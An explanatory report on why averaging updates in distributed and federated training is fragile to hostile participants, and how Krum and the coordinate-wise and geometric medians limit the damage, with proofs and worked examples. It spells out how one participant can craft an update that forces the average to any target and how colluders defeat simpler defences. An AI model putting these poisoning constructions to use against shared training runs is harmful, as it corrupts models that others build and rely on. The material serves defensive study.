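# Why averaging is fragile to hostile updates, and how medians differ

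## What is averaged in shared training, and what can a hostile participant send?

Distributed training fits one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer works on its own share of the data and sends its result to a central server, which usually averages the results to make a single change to the model. Averaging takes little computation and cancels much of the random error, but one participant can move the average anywhere by sending an extreme enough number. Statisticians faced the same weakness decades ago in ordinary samples of measurements, and one of their remedies was to use the median instead. But a model is a very long list of numbers, and there is more than one way to take a median of long lists.

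### One round of training

The numbers in that list are the model's parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model does on some data, and training means changing the parameters until the loss is low. The gradient holds one slope per parameter, which is how fast the loss rises as that parameter goes up. A training step therefore moves every parameter a little way against its slope. For example, a model might have a single parameter x and the loss (x − 5)². At x = 3 the slope is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is 3 − 0.1 × (−4) = 3.4, and the loss drops from 4 to 2.56. Computing a large model's slopes over all the data at every step would take far too long, so the computer estimates them from a small random sample, which makes every estimate a bit off.

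Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the usual way to share this work. The server sends the current parameters x to n participants. Each participant estimates the gradient on its own sample and returns the estimate, which is its update, v. The server puts the n updates through an aggregation rule F, meaning any function that turns them into one vector, and takes the step

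new x = x − γ · F(v₁, …, vₙ)

where γ is the step size. Then the next round begins. If F is the average and everyone is honest and samples from the same data, the individual errors partly cancel: the average of 100 independent estimates has about a tenth of the error of one.

In federated learning, participants train a shared model while keeping their own data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for phones, whose photos and typed messages make good training data but are too private to collect. Because uploads are slow, each phone takes many gradient steps before it reports, so it sends back a changed model and not a gradient. The server averages the changed models, weighting each by the number of examples it was trained on. The weights add up to one, so this is the same as adding the weighted average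 of the *changes* to the old model. If a phone with 100 examples moved some parameter by +2 and a phone with 300 examples moved it by −1, the server moves it by 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.25. Boutros (2026) explains in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that medicine has the same need, because there may be plenty of patients in total but their records are scattered across health systems that cannot easily pool them.

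In the early large runs over the internet, the organisers chose who could take part, but that has changed. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters in a run that anyone with the hardware could join. Each participant took 30 local steps per round, then shared a heavily compressed version of the resulting change to the model. The combined change was a plain average of the participants' changes. *Agora* (2026) describes another open run, which trained a smaller model, with 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days. It had 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards.

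### Hostile participants and faulty machines

A hostile participant may send any vector at all. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that it knows the aggregation rule and everyone else's updates, and that it can collude with other hostile participants. Such a participant is called "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing. Here f is the number of hostile participants and δ = f/n is their share. The server is honest but doesn't know which participants are hostile. Hostile participants cannot alter the honest updates, and in most analyses every participant counts equally. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) drops the weighting by data size because a participant could otherwise gain influence by claiming to hold more data.

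Few real attackers would know all this. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because a guarantee that holds against such a participant also holds against a less capable one, and against accidents. Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and lopsided samples as practical causes of bad updates, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2023), a primer on the field, adds corrupt data.

Faulty hardware is another cause. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Meta's count of six unplanned interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two. They paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. On some of the faulty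 machines, individual values were wrong by a factor of hundreds or more, but so few values were affected that the gradient as a whole hardly changed. At the worst step on the worst machine, the error was about 5% of the true gradient's length. Even so, fine-tuning on some of the machines produced sudden jumps in the loss, and a few of those jumps ruined the model.

Hardware faults can also steer the model towards different weights while the training loss looks normal, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports many such cases. The size of an error is a poor guide to how much harm it does. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some large errors fade as training goes on, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. Still, most hardware faults are a far milder problem than the theory's hostile participant, who can deliberately send the worst possible vector.

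### Why the server cannot simply check

Fully checking each update before using it would mean repeating the participant's computation on the participant's data. Blanchard and colleagues point out that moving the data and redoing the work defeats the purpose of sharing the work. In federated learning, the server does not have the data at all.

The server could instead throw out updates that look unlike the rest. This works fairly well when everyone holds similar data, but phone users don't. McMahan and colleagues stress that one user's data will not represent the whole population. For example, if a keyboard model is trained mostly on English speakers, an honest update from someone who types in Welsh will look strange. Cambus and colleagues assume that when honest data differ, the server cannot tell a hostile update from an honest but unusual one.

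A system can partly check updates before averaging them. In the *Covenant-72B* run, a validator tested some participants each round by applying each one's update to the model and measuring the loss on a small batch of data before and after. It also compared the improvement on the data it had assigned to a participant with the improvement on other data. A participant who copies a neighbour's update tends to fail that test. The system also rescaled updates relative to their median length, so that no single large one could dominate. The finished model beats LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size trained in a data centre, on some benchmarks and trails it on others, which is good evidence that open training can work. It is much weaker evidence that the checks would stop a determined attacker, because a small batch can miss damage that only shows up on other data, and whatever passes the checks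 still goes into an average.

So a good deal depends on the aggregation rule itself, and on how it behaves when some of its inputs are bad.

### Lengths, objectives and the breakdown point

A vector is a list of numbers, and its length can be measured in more than one way. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. For the vector (3, −4), the ℓ1 norm is 3 + 4 = 7, the distance a pedestrian covers on a street grid, and the ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. The distance between two vectors is the length of their difference. With a single coordinate, both norms equal the absolute value, but with many coordinates they can differ greatly. For example, a vector of a million ones has an ℓ1 norm of 1,000,000 and an ℓ2 norm of 1,000.

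An aggregation rule can be defined by choosing a penalty for being far from an input and returning the point where the sum of the penalties over all the inputs is smallest. This sum is the objective, and the rule returns its minimiser. In one dimension, statisticians call such rules M-estimators. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, defines them as minimisers of the sum of ρ(xᵢ − T), where T is the candidate point and ρ is the penalty. For the inputs 1, 2 and 6, the squared distance is minimised at the average, 3, with a total of 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. The plain distance is minimised at the median, 2, with a total of 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 (at 3 it would be 6).

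If the 6 in 1, 2, 6 becomes 6,000,000, the average jumps to 2,000,001 and the median stays at 2. The breakdown point measures this difference as the smallest fraction of the inputs whose replacement can move the result without limit. Replacing one of n inputs is enough to do this to the average, so its breakdown point is 1/n. For the median of three numbers, it takes replacing two, so its breakdown point is 2/3.

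Sources define the breakdown point differently. Loh's slides and a set of MIT lecture notes, *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), use the *largest* fraction that a rule tolerates, so the average has a breakdown point of 0 rather than 1/n. From here on, this report uses the smallest fraction that breaks the rule, which is 1/n more than the figure in those sources.

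The breakdown point comes from the robust statistics of the 1960s. Frank Hampel coined the term in his 1968 thesis at Berkeley and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, credits an earlier paper by Hodges on the "tolerance of extreme values" as his inspiration. His own definition was about the limit of very large samples, and he writes that he never felt the need for a general version for finite ones. David Donoho and Peter Huber supplied that version in 1982 and 1983. It counts how many of the n inputs have to change to cause breakdown, which makes it the natural definition for a server with n participants.

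The breakdown point is a blunt measure, because a rule that has not broken down can still have an arbitrarily large finite error. An alternative is to measure what fraction of inputs can move the result by a given distance, and *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) develops a version of this. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, defend the blunt version, arguing that replacing infinity with a large number would remove the simplicity that makes the concept useful.

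### Why a hostile half always wins

The breakdown point cannot go much above one half for rules that are translation equivariant. This means that if you add the same vector c to every input, the result moves by exactly c. The average and the medians all have this property. It is reasonable to want, since without it the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of origin.

Oja (2005), in a comment published under the same title as Hampel's, gives the argument in one line. Split an even number of inputs into two halves, A and B, and write T(A, B) for the result. Suppose first that the hostile participants hold A and shift all of it by c. The result is T(A + c, B). Suppose instead that they hold B and shift it by −c, which gives T(A, B − c). The first set of inputs is the second set with c added to everything, so

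T(A + c, B) = T(A, B − c) + c.

The two results are a distance c apart, so at least one of them is at least c/2 from the original T(A, B). Because c can be arbitrarily large, at least one of the two halves can move the result arbitrarily far.

Davies and Gather give an example with six numbers: 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, and the same three with some λ added to each. Let λ be 1,000. The right answer is then near 1.5 if the low cluster is honest, and near 1,001.5 if the high cluster is honest. The clusters have exactly the same shape, so the six numbers alone can't show which is honest. A single consistent answer is also impossible once bad points outnumber good ones, according to the University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025), from a course on robust machine learning.

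For n participants, the exact ceiling is n/2 rounded up to a whole number, then divided by n, which gives three out of five or three out of six. Rousseeuw (2005), in a further comment under that title, notes that statisticians have known this since Donoho's work of 1982, and that some rules reach the ceiling. The medians are among these rules.

A rule can exceed the ceiling on the breakdown point if its output need not shift with its inputs. Oja remarks that a rule that returns the same vector for all inputs never breaks down, but such a rule learns nothing from them. Davies and Gather give a more useful example, in which the statistician knows in advance what range the answer lies in, and a rule that uses this range can reach a breakdown point of 1. Training also has a fixed reference point, because an update of zero leaves the model unchanged. A server can therefore cap the length of every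 update, so that hostile participants can't make the average arbitrarily large, however many there are. But if they are in the majority and all send the same vector at the cap, they can still push the model some way in a direction they choose, and can repeat this every round.

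## Why does minimising squared distances let one participant choose the result?

Plain averaging does not limit the length of an update. Its breakdown point is 1/n because its objective squares each distance, which makes a distant input count for more than a near one, with no upper limit.

### From squared distances to the average

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the updates and let z be a candidate for the result. The objective is

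Σ‖xᵢ − z‖²

where Σ means a sum over all n updates. At the lowest point of the objective its gradient is zero. Each term contributes −2(xᵢ − z) to that gradient, so the differences xᵢ − z must add up to zero. This happens when nz equals the sum of the updates, which makes z their average, x̄.

A zero gradient could also mark a highest point, so the proof needs one more step. Write xᵢ − z as (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − z) and expand the square. The cross terms add up to zero, because the deviations from an average always cancel. What remains is

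Σ‖xᵢ − z‖² = Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² + n‖x̄ − z‖²

*On the cost of essentially fair clusterings* (2018) lists this identity as folklore. The first term on the right doesn't depend on z, and the second is zero only when z = x̄, so the average is the only minimiser. The numbers 1, 2 and 6 from earlier have an average of 3, and their squared distances from it total 14. At z = 2 the identity gives 14 + 3 × 1 = 17, which matches the direct sum, 1 + 0 + 16.

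### How hard each input pulls

The pull of an input is minus the gradient of its term, which is 2(xᵢ − z). It points from the candidate towards the input, and its strength is twice the distance between them, just as an ideal spring pulls in proportion to how far it is stretched. The pulls balance at the average. For the inputs 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3, and the pulls there are −4, −2 and +6.

If the 6 moves to 600, it pulls on the result at 3 with a force of 1,194, while the other two inputs pull back with a combined force of 6. The result moves right, stretching the two short springs until they balance the third at 201. One input has outweighed two simply by being far away. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) uses the same picture for the geometric median, where every participant pulls with a force of one at any distance.

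### One vector is enough

Blanchard and colleagues prove that the problem goes beyond the plain average. Take any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed, non-zero weight and adds up the results:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ

Let U be any vector at all, and let the last participant be hostile. It sends

vₙ = (U − λ₁v₁ − … − λₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

When the server multiplies this update by λₙ and adds the other terms, everything cancels except U. The proof works for any number of coordinates and honest participants. The server could prevent this by setting λₙ to zero, but, as Blanchard and colleagues note, it would first have to identify the hostile participant.

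For the plain average every weight is 1/n, and the formula simplifies to

vₙ = U + (n − 1)(U − m)

where m is the honest mean. The hostile participant overshoots its target by n − 1 times the gap between the target and the honest mean. Adding honest participants therefore doesn't prevent the attack. It only means that the hostile vector has to be longer, and a long vector costs no more to send than a short one.

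If the server weights updates by data size, a participant who claims to hold half of all the data can move the average to any target. Their update only has to overshoot the target by the distance between the target and the weighted average of the other updates.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule with this weakness "arbitrarily manipulable by a single voter", meaning that for any target and any reports from the others, one participant can submit a report that makes the result exactly equal to the target. This is worse than a breakdown point of 1/n alone implies, because the participant can also choose where the result lands.

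The lemma covers only weights that the server fixes in advance, so a rule whose weights depend on the updates may still prevent one participant from choosing the result.

### Ten participants, one of them hostile

Suppose a model has one parameter and nine honest participants send 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.4. Their mean is 1.0. A tenth participant wants the average to be −1, so it sends

−1 + 9 × (−1 − 1) = −19

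The ten numbers now add up to 9 − 19 = −10, and the average is −1. The pulls balance at −1 because the hostile value lies 18 away and the nine honest values lie 2 away on average, which also totals 18. The median of the same ten numbers is 0.95.

An average of −1 has the right size but the wrong sign, so the model takes a step of normal length uphill. For the same loss as before, (x − 5)², the true slope at x = 5.5 is 1.0. With a step size of 0.1, the correct step would lower x to 5.4, but the hostile participant's step raises it to 5.6, where the slope is steeper.

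If the participant keeps sending −19 times the honest mean, x moves 20% further from 5 in every round. After ten rounds, the distance grows from 0.5 to about 3.1 and the loss from 0.25 to about 9.6. Ten honest rounds would have cut the loss to about 0.003. An attacker who wants to be less obvious can send −9 times the honest mean, which makes the average zero and stops training.

### Attacking without seeing the other updates

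The attacker in this example knows the honest mean, but needs it only to hit the target exactly. In a group of ten, a participant who sends v adds v/10 to the average whatever the others send. If the attacker wrongly guesses that the honest mean is 0.5, it sends −1 + 9 × (−1 − 0.5) = −14.5. The average is then −0.55 instead of −1, which still moves training backwards.

The attacker can often guess better than that because, like every other participant, it has the current parameters. It can compute an honest gradient on its own data and use it as an estimate of the others' gradients.

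Even random updates can make averaging fail. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 20 workers. They replaced the updates of six workers with random vectors, drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 200, without using any information about the other workers. Averaging failed, as expected, since six such vectors among 20 add a random error with a standard deviation of about 24 to every coordinate of the average.

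Smaller numbers also did damage in an experiment in *Flag Aggregator* (Almasi, Mishra and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used plain averaging with 15 workers, of whom zero, one, two or three sent uniformly random gradients. Over 50 passes through the data, accuracy suffered heavily even when only one worker sent random values. The paper's standard task is training ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes.

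The random values in the set-up lie between 0 and 1, so their mean is 0.5. One worker in 15 sending these values adds about 0.03 to every coordinate of the average, and three add 0.1. This error has the same sign in every round, so it doesn't cancel out. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so a vector of these values has a Euclidean norm of about 1,900, far larger than that of a typical gradient.

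Almasi and colleagues meant these workers to represent physical faults rather than attacks. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that averaging is fragile in ordinary use, but it probably understates what a deliberate attacker could do.

### Why people square the distances anyway

The usual justification goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss, who used least squares in astronomy and surveying. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gauss law* quotes the principle he set down in 1809: when someone measures a quantity many times under the same conditions and with the same accuracy, the arithmetic mean is the most probable value. From this he derived a formula for how likely an error of size e is,

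(h/√π) · exp(−h²e²)

which is the normal distribution, with h larger for more accurate measurements. To get the likelihood of a whole set of measurements, multiply their individual densities together. The logarithm of the product is a constant minus h² times the sum of squared distances. So if errors are normal, the value that makes the data most likely is the one with the least squares, which is the average.

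The assumption of normal errors gives the mean less independent support than it seems to, because Gauss assumed that one should use the mean and derived the normal distribution from that, as the encyclopedia's article on his life, *Gauss, Carl Friedrich*, explains. A better reason to expect normal errors is that sums of many small independent errors tend towards a normal distribution. An honest gradient estimate is an average over many examples, so its error is often close to normal.

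Least squares is the right method when every participant is honest and the errors are normally distributed, but a hostile update doesn't follow that distribution. The nine honest values in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so −19 lies more than 77 standard deviations from their mean. Under a normal distribution, a value that far out is about 10¹³⁰⁰ times less likely than one at the centre. Moving the centre towards −19 therefore increases the likelihood enormously, even though the nine honest values then fit badly.

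Averaging has a second advantage that doesn't depend on normal errors. If n honest updates are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ², so their average has variance nσ²/n² = σ²/n. With many normally distributed values, the median's variance is about 57% higher. A weighted average whose weights add up to one has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when all the weights are equal. The plain average is therefore the most accurate of these weighted averages, but by the lemma a single participant can control any of them that gives everyone some weight.

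### Two patches that fail

The most natural fix is to delete the obvious outliers and average the rest. This works in the ten-value example because −19 stands out, but it works much less well in high dimensions.

Suppose each coordinate of an honest update has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. With d coordinates, an honest update then lies about √d from the true mean, because many small errors add up. A hostile vector at the same distance doesn't look odd. Honest errors mostly cancel in the average because they point in different directions. But if a fraction δ of the participants are hostile and their vectors all point the same way, they shift the average by about δ√d.

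In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) show that the error that can survive the removal of obvious outliers scales with the fraction of hostile participants times the square root of the number of coordinates. With a million coordinates and 10% hostile participants, that is 100 times the standard deviation of a single coordinate. With 10,000 participants, the random error of the honest mean is only about 10 times that standard deviation. Their method looks for a direction in which the vectors are unusually spread out, because a small fraction of bad points can shift the average a long way only if many of them lie far out in the same direction.

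Another idea is to select a single update instead of combining them, choosing the one with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule withstands one hostile participant but not two, although one might expect it to be safer because the chosen update should be close to all the others, including those from the honest majority.

Suppose eight honest participants send 0 and the two colluders send 900 and 100. The average of all ten is 100. The squared distances from an honest vector to the others total 900² + 100² = 820,000. From the vector at 100, they total 8 × 100² + 800² = 720,000, so the rule selects it.

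The identity at the start of this section shows that a candidate's total squared distance to the received updates is a constant plus n times its squared distance from their average. Minimising this total therefore selects the received update nearest the average, and a hostile participant controls that average. One colluder can submit a vector that moves the average away from the honest updates, and another can submit a vector at the new average, which is then selected. A lone attacker can't do both, because the vector that moves the average ends up much further from it than the honest vectors are.

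The colluders can move the result as far as they like. If the first sends nine million, the second can send one million and win again. A third colluder lets them move the result further without sending more extreme values. If seven honest updates are at 0, two hostile ones at 900 and one at 200, the average is 200. The vector at 200 wins because its squared distances to the others add up to 1,260,000, compared with 1,660,000 for a vector at 0.

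### How Krum leaves out the distant vectors

Blanchard and colleagues first consider a majority rule, which means checking every group of n − f updates and keeping the most tightly packed one. This handles distant vectors well, but the number of groups grows very quickly. With 100 participants, 20 of them hostile, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups.

Their rule, Krum, gets a similar effect cheaply. It takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 nearest other updates and adds up the squared distances to those alone. The update with the lowest score becomes the result. With ten participants and two of them hostile, each score counts six neighbours:

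| Update | Total over all others | Krum score (six nearest) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (each of eight honest) | 820,000 | 0 |
| 100 (hostile) | 720,000 | 60,000 |
| 900 (hostile) | 7,120,000 | 4,690,000 |

The vector at 900 no longer enters any honest vector's score, so it can't make those scores worse. The score of the vector at 100 still includes six honest neighbours, each at a distance of 100.

This holds in general, provided that n is greater than 2f + 2. An honest update's score leaves out the f + 1 furthest of the n − 1 other updates. At most f of those are hostile, so at least one is honest. Every neighbour the score does count, hostile or not, is therefore no further away than some honest update, and hostile participants can't inflate the score beyond what the honest spread allows. For a hostile update, at most f − 1 of the others are hostile, so at least n − 2f − 1 of its counted neighbours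 are honest. It must be close to them to win, so Krum may still pick a hostile update, but only one that resembles an honest update fairly closely.

Krum still squares its distances. Cutting off the distant vectors protects it, but the server needs a value for f to do this. If the server wrongly assumes that f = 0 in the example with three colluders, it counts eight neighbours and again selects the vector at 200, which has the lower score, 770,000 against 850,000.

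Overestimating the number of hostile participants is safer than underestimating it, but it raises the bound on Krum's error. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) bounds Krum's squared error by a multiple of the variance of the honest updates. When two of ten participants are hostile, the multiple is 8 if the server assumes two and 12 if it assumes four.

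### What Krum costs

Comparing every pair of updates from n participants takes time proportional to n², while averaging them takes time proportional to n. With 1,000 participants, a round requires computing about half a million distances, each over every parameter of the model.

The loss of accuracy matters more. Krum uses one update and discards the rest, so it loses the reduction in variance that made averaging attractive. When Xie and colleagues trained without attackers, Krum was one of the two slowest rules they compared. A reviewer of the NIPS 2017 conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, also objected that the method slows training.

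The guarantee also requires the error in honest updates to be small compared with the length of the true gradient. For ten participants, two of them hostile, the formula that Blanchard and colleagues give requires the gradient to be more than six times as long as the typical error of one honest update. Participants can reduce the error by using more data per update, but it falls only with the square root of the amount, so a sixfold reduction takes 36 times as much data. As training approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks and the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the model reaches a region where the loss is almost flat relative to the noise. Inside that region, hostile participants can disguise their updates as noise and bias the choice.

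Multi-Krum recovers some of the lost accuracy by averaging the m updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues suggested a version of it in 2017, and practitioners came to prefer it. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues first proved it robust in 2026, in a paper that shares its main title, *Byzantine Machine Learning*, with the earlier primer. Their proof requires only n > 2f, but it applies to scores that count one more neighbour than the original.

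The robustness coefficient κ is the largest possible ratio of a rule's squared error, measured from the honest mean, to the variance of the honest updates. With ten participants, two of them hostile, the bounds on κ are 1 and about 7.8 for Krum, and about 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum with m = 8. Multi-Krum has a lower upper bound, but the ranges overlap, so for a group of this size the case for preferring it still rests on experiments.

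## How do the coordinate-wise and geometric medians limit a hostile minority?

Krum keeps distant updates out of its scores, but it requires an estimate of how many participants are hostile. A median doesn't need that estimate, and it keeps every update in its objective. Each update pulls on the result with the same force, regardless of its distance.

### In one dimension, the median counts inputs

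Suppose each update is a single number. Without the square, the objective is

Σ|xᵢ − z|

The term |xᵢ − z| has slope −1 when z is to the left of xᵢ and +1 when z is to the right, so each input pulls the result towards itself with a force of one. The total pull at z is the number of inputs to its right minus the number to its left. The objective is lowest where the two sides balance, which is at a median.

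In the earlier example, nine honest participants sent values from 0.6 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1, and a hostile one sent −19. Every point between 0.9 and 1.0 has five values on each side, so it minimises the objective. The usual convention is to take the midpoint, 0.95. With an odd number of inputs, the median is the middle input, which can hold it in place with any force up to one.

*The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026) gives a small example of how the median doesn't depend on how far away an outlier is. For the values 0, 0, 1, 1, any number from 0 to 1 is a median. Adding a 7 makes 1 the only median, and replacing the 7 with any larger number doesn't change that.

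The hostile participant in the group of ten therefore gains nothing by sending −19, since any value up to 0.9 gives the same median. The honest median is 1.0, and one hostile participant can move it no further than 0.95 or 1.05.

In general, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest values whenever f is less than n/2. Suppose it were higher than every honest value. All n − f honest inputs would then pull it left, and at most f hostile inputs would pull it right. Since n − f is greater than f, the pulls couldn't balance. The same argument rules out a median below every honest value.

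At least half of the n inputs lie at or below the median, and at most f of those are hostile, so at least n/2 − f honest values lie at or below it. The same bound holds for honest values at or above it. If one of ten participants is hostile, there are at least four honest values on each side. If four are hostile, the bound guarantees only one, so the median can end up near the edge of the honest range.

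### Two medians in many dimensions

Real updates have many coordinates, and the result depends on which norm measures the distances. With the ℓ1 norm, the objective is the sum of all the absolute differences in all the coordinates. Grouping these by coordinate gives

Σᵢ‖xᵢ − z‖₁ = Σᵢ|xᵢ₁ − z₁| + Σᵢ|xᵢ₂ − z₂| + …

where xᵢ₁ is the first coordinate of the i-th update. Each sum on the right contains only one coordinate of z, so the server can minimise them separately. The result is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of the first coordinates, then of the second coordinates, and so on. The one-dimensional guarantee holds in each of them. The result therefore lies in the smallest box that contains all the honest updates and has its sides parallel to the axes.

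With the ordinary Euclidean norm, left unsquared, the objective is Σ‖xᵢ − z‖ and its minimiser is the geometric median. The coordinates no longer separate. The pull of an input is

(xᵢ − z) / ‖xᵢ − z‖

This vector has length one and points from the candidate towards the input. The squared objective's pull, 2(xᵢ − z), has the same direction but grows with distance. The geometric median is the point where the unit vectors add to zero. If the candidate lies exactly on an input, that input can offset a pull of up to one in any direction, so the candidate is the geometric median if the other inputs' combined pull has a length of at most one.

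In a mechanical model, a table has a hole at the position of each input. A string runs through each hole, with equal weights hanging from the lower ends and a single knot joining the strings on top of the table. Without friction, the knot settles at the geometric median. Each string pulls on the knot with the same force, however far away its hole is.

The geometric median is centuries older than federated learning. Minsker and Strawn (2023), in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, trace it to Fermat, Torricelli and Weber. Fermat asked for the point with the smallest total distance to three given points, and Weber studied the problem in 1909 to decide where to locate industry. The median is unique unless all the points lie on one line, where there may be an interval of medians, as in one dimension.

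### Five points in a plane

Suppose four honest participants send (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean and both medians are at the origin. A hostile fifth participant then sends (M, 0), where M is at least 1.

The average moves to (M/5, 0). At M = 1,000 it is at (200, 0), far outside the honest group.

In order, the first coordinates are −1, 0, 0, 1 and M, and the second coordinates are −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Both lists have median 0, so the coordinate-wise median stays at the origin for every M.

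The geometric median does move. By symmetry it lies on the horizontal axis, at some point (x, 0) with x between 0 and 1. The honest points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) pull in opposite directions with equal force, so they cancel. The hostile point pulls right with a force of 1. The points (0, 1) and (0, −1) pull diagonally. Their vertical parts cancel, and each pulls left with a force of x/√(1 + x²). The forces balance when

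2x / √(1 + x²) = 1

Squaring gives 4x² = 1 + x², so x = 1/√3, or about 0.577. M does not appear in the equation because the hostile point affects the result only through its direction, so sending (1,000,000, 0) has the same effect as sending (1, 0).

The geometric median limits the damage from extreme vectors, but a moderate vector can shift it more than it shifts the average. At M = 1 the average moves by 0.2, and it moves further than the geometric median only when M exceeds about 2.9.

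### Minsker's lemma

The example suggests that the geometric median stays near any place where most of the inputs lie. Minsker (2015), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, proved a precise version. Let x* be the geometric median of n points and let z be any fixed point, such as the true gradient. Suppose that more than a share 1 − α of the points lie within a distance r of z, where α is less than one half. Then

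‖x* − z‖ ≤ C_α r, where C_α = (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

The proof is by contradiction. Let D be the distance from x* to z, and suppose that D is greater than C_α r. We will show that the pulls then can't balance.

The near points all lie in a ball of radius r around z. Viewed from x*, this ball fits inside a cone around the direction of z. The sine of the cone's half-angle is r/D, which is less than 1/C_α because D > C_α r. Each near point pulls x* with a unit vector inside the cone. The component of that pull toward z is the cosine of the angle between the unit vector and the direction of z, so it is greater than √(1 − 1/C_α²).

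Fewer than αn points remain. At worst, each of them pulls directly away from z with a force of one. The total pull towards z is therefore greater than

(1 − α)n · √(1 − 1/C_α²) − αn

The formula for C_α makes this expression zero. The expression is zero when √(1 − 1/C_α²) = α/(1 − α), and squaring both sides gives 1/C_α² = 1 − α²/(1 − α)² = (1 − 2α)/(1 − α)², which matches the formula above. The total pull towards z is greater than zero, so a small step from x* towards z would reduce the sum of distances. But x* already minimises that sum, which is a contradiction. So D is at most C_α r.

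| α | C_α |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.03 |
| 0.4 | 1.34 |
| 0.45 | 1.74 |

If every honest update lies within r of z, α can be arbitrarily close to the hostile share δ, so the bound also holds with α = δ. With 20% hostile participants, the geometric median is at most about 1.03 times as far from z as the furthest honest update. This factor rises to about 1.74 with 45% hostile participants and 3.6 with 49%, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half.

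In the five-point example, r is 1, δ is 0.2 and the distance of 0.577 is well inside the bound of 1.03. But another arrangement reaches the bound exactly. Let z be the origin, and put four honest points at (0.968, 0.25), four more at (0.968, −0.25) and two hostile points far to the right on the horizontal axis. All eight honest points are at distance 1 from z. At (1.033, 0), each honest point pulls left with a force of 0.25, for a total of 2, which balances the rightward pull of 1 from each hostile point. The geometric median is therefore at (1.033, 0), and no smaller constant would work for every arrangement.

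The lemma is only as good as r, and in high dimensions even honest updates can lie far from the true gradient.

Minsker's main concern was honest data with occasional wild errors. Suppose 20 independent estimates each have a 10% chance of being further than r from the truth. Because C_α is about 1.3 at α = 38.9%, the geometric median can miss by more than 1.3r only if more than 38.9% of the estimates are further than r from the truth. Minsker's bound on the probability of this is about 0.3%, so the median is within 1.3r of the truth more than 99% of the time, while each estimate is within r only 90% of the time. The method also tolerates some arbitrary outliers, although the probability bound becomes weaker.

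### A shorter proof with a larger constant

The lemma uses the furthest of the near points, so a few unusual honest updates can force r to be large. An argument in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) uses the average distance instead and needs only the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Let z be the honest mean and let D be its distance from the geometric median x*. An honest update at a distance a from z is at least D − a from x*. A hostile update at a distance b from z is at least b − D from x*. Now add up the distances from x* to all the updates. Compared with the total from z, this total is larger by at least (n − 2f)D minus twice the sum of the honest distances a. But x* has the smallest total of any point, so this difference can't be positive. Rearranging gives

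D ≤ [2(n − f) / (n − 2f)] × (average distance of an honest update from z)

With two hostile participants out of ten, the factor is 16/6, or about 2.67. Minsker's factor in the same case is 1.03, but it multiplies the largest honest distance rather than the average one. The shorter proof therefore gives a tighter bound when a few honest updates lie much further out than the rest.

*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) measures honest spread by the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates, and obtains the same factor. The geometric median lies within 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) radii of the ball's centre. The median can fall outside the ball, and the paper gives an arrangement of updates in which it lies about 1.09 radii from the centre.

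### How many hostile participants break a median

Both bounds are finite as long as f is less than n/2. Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown points of affine equivariant estimators of multivariate location and covariance matrices*, established the exact breakdown point of the geometric median:

⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ / n

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. The result equals the ceiling for translation-equivariant rules given earlier.

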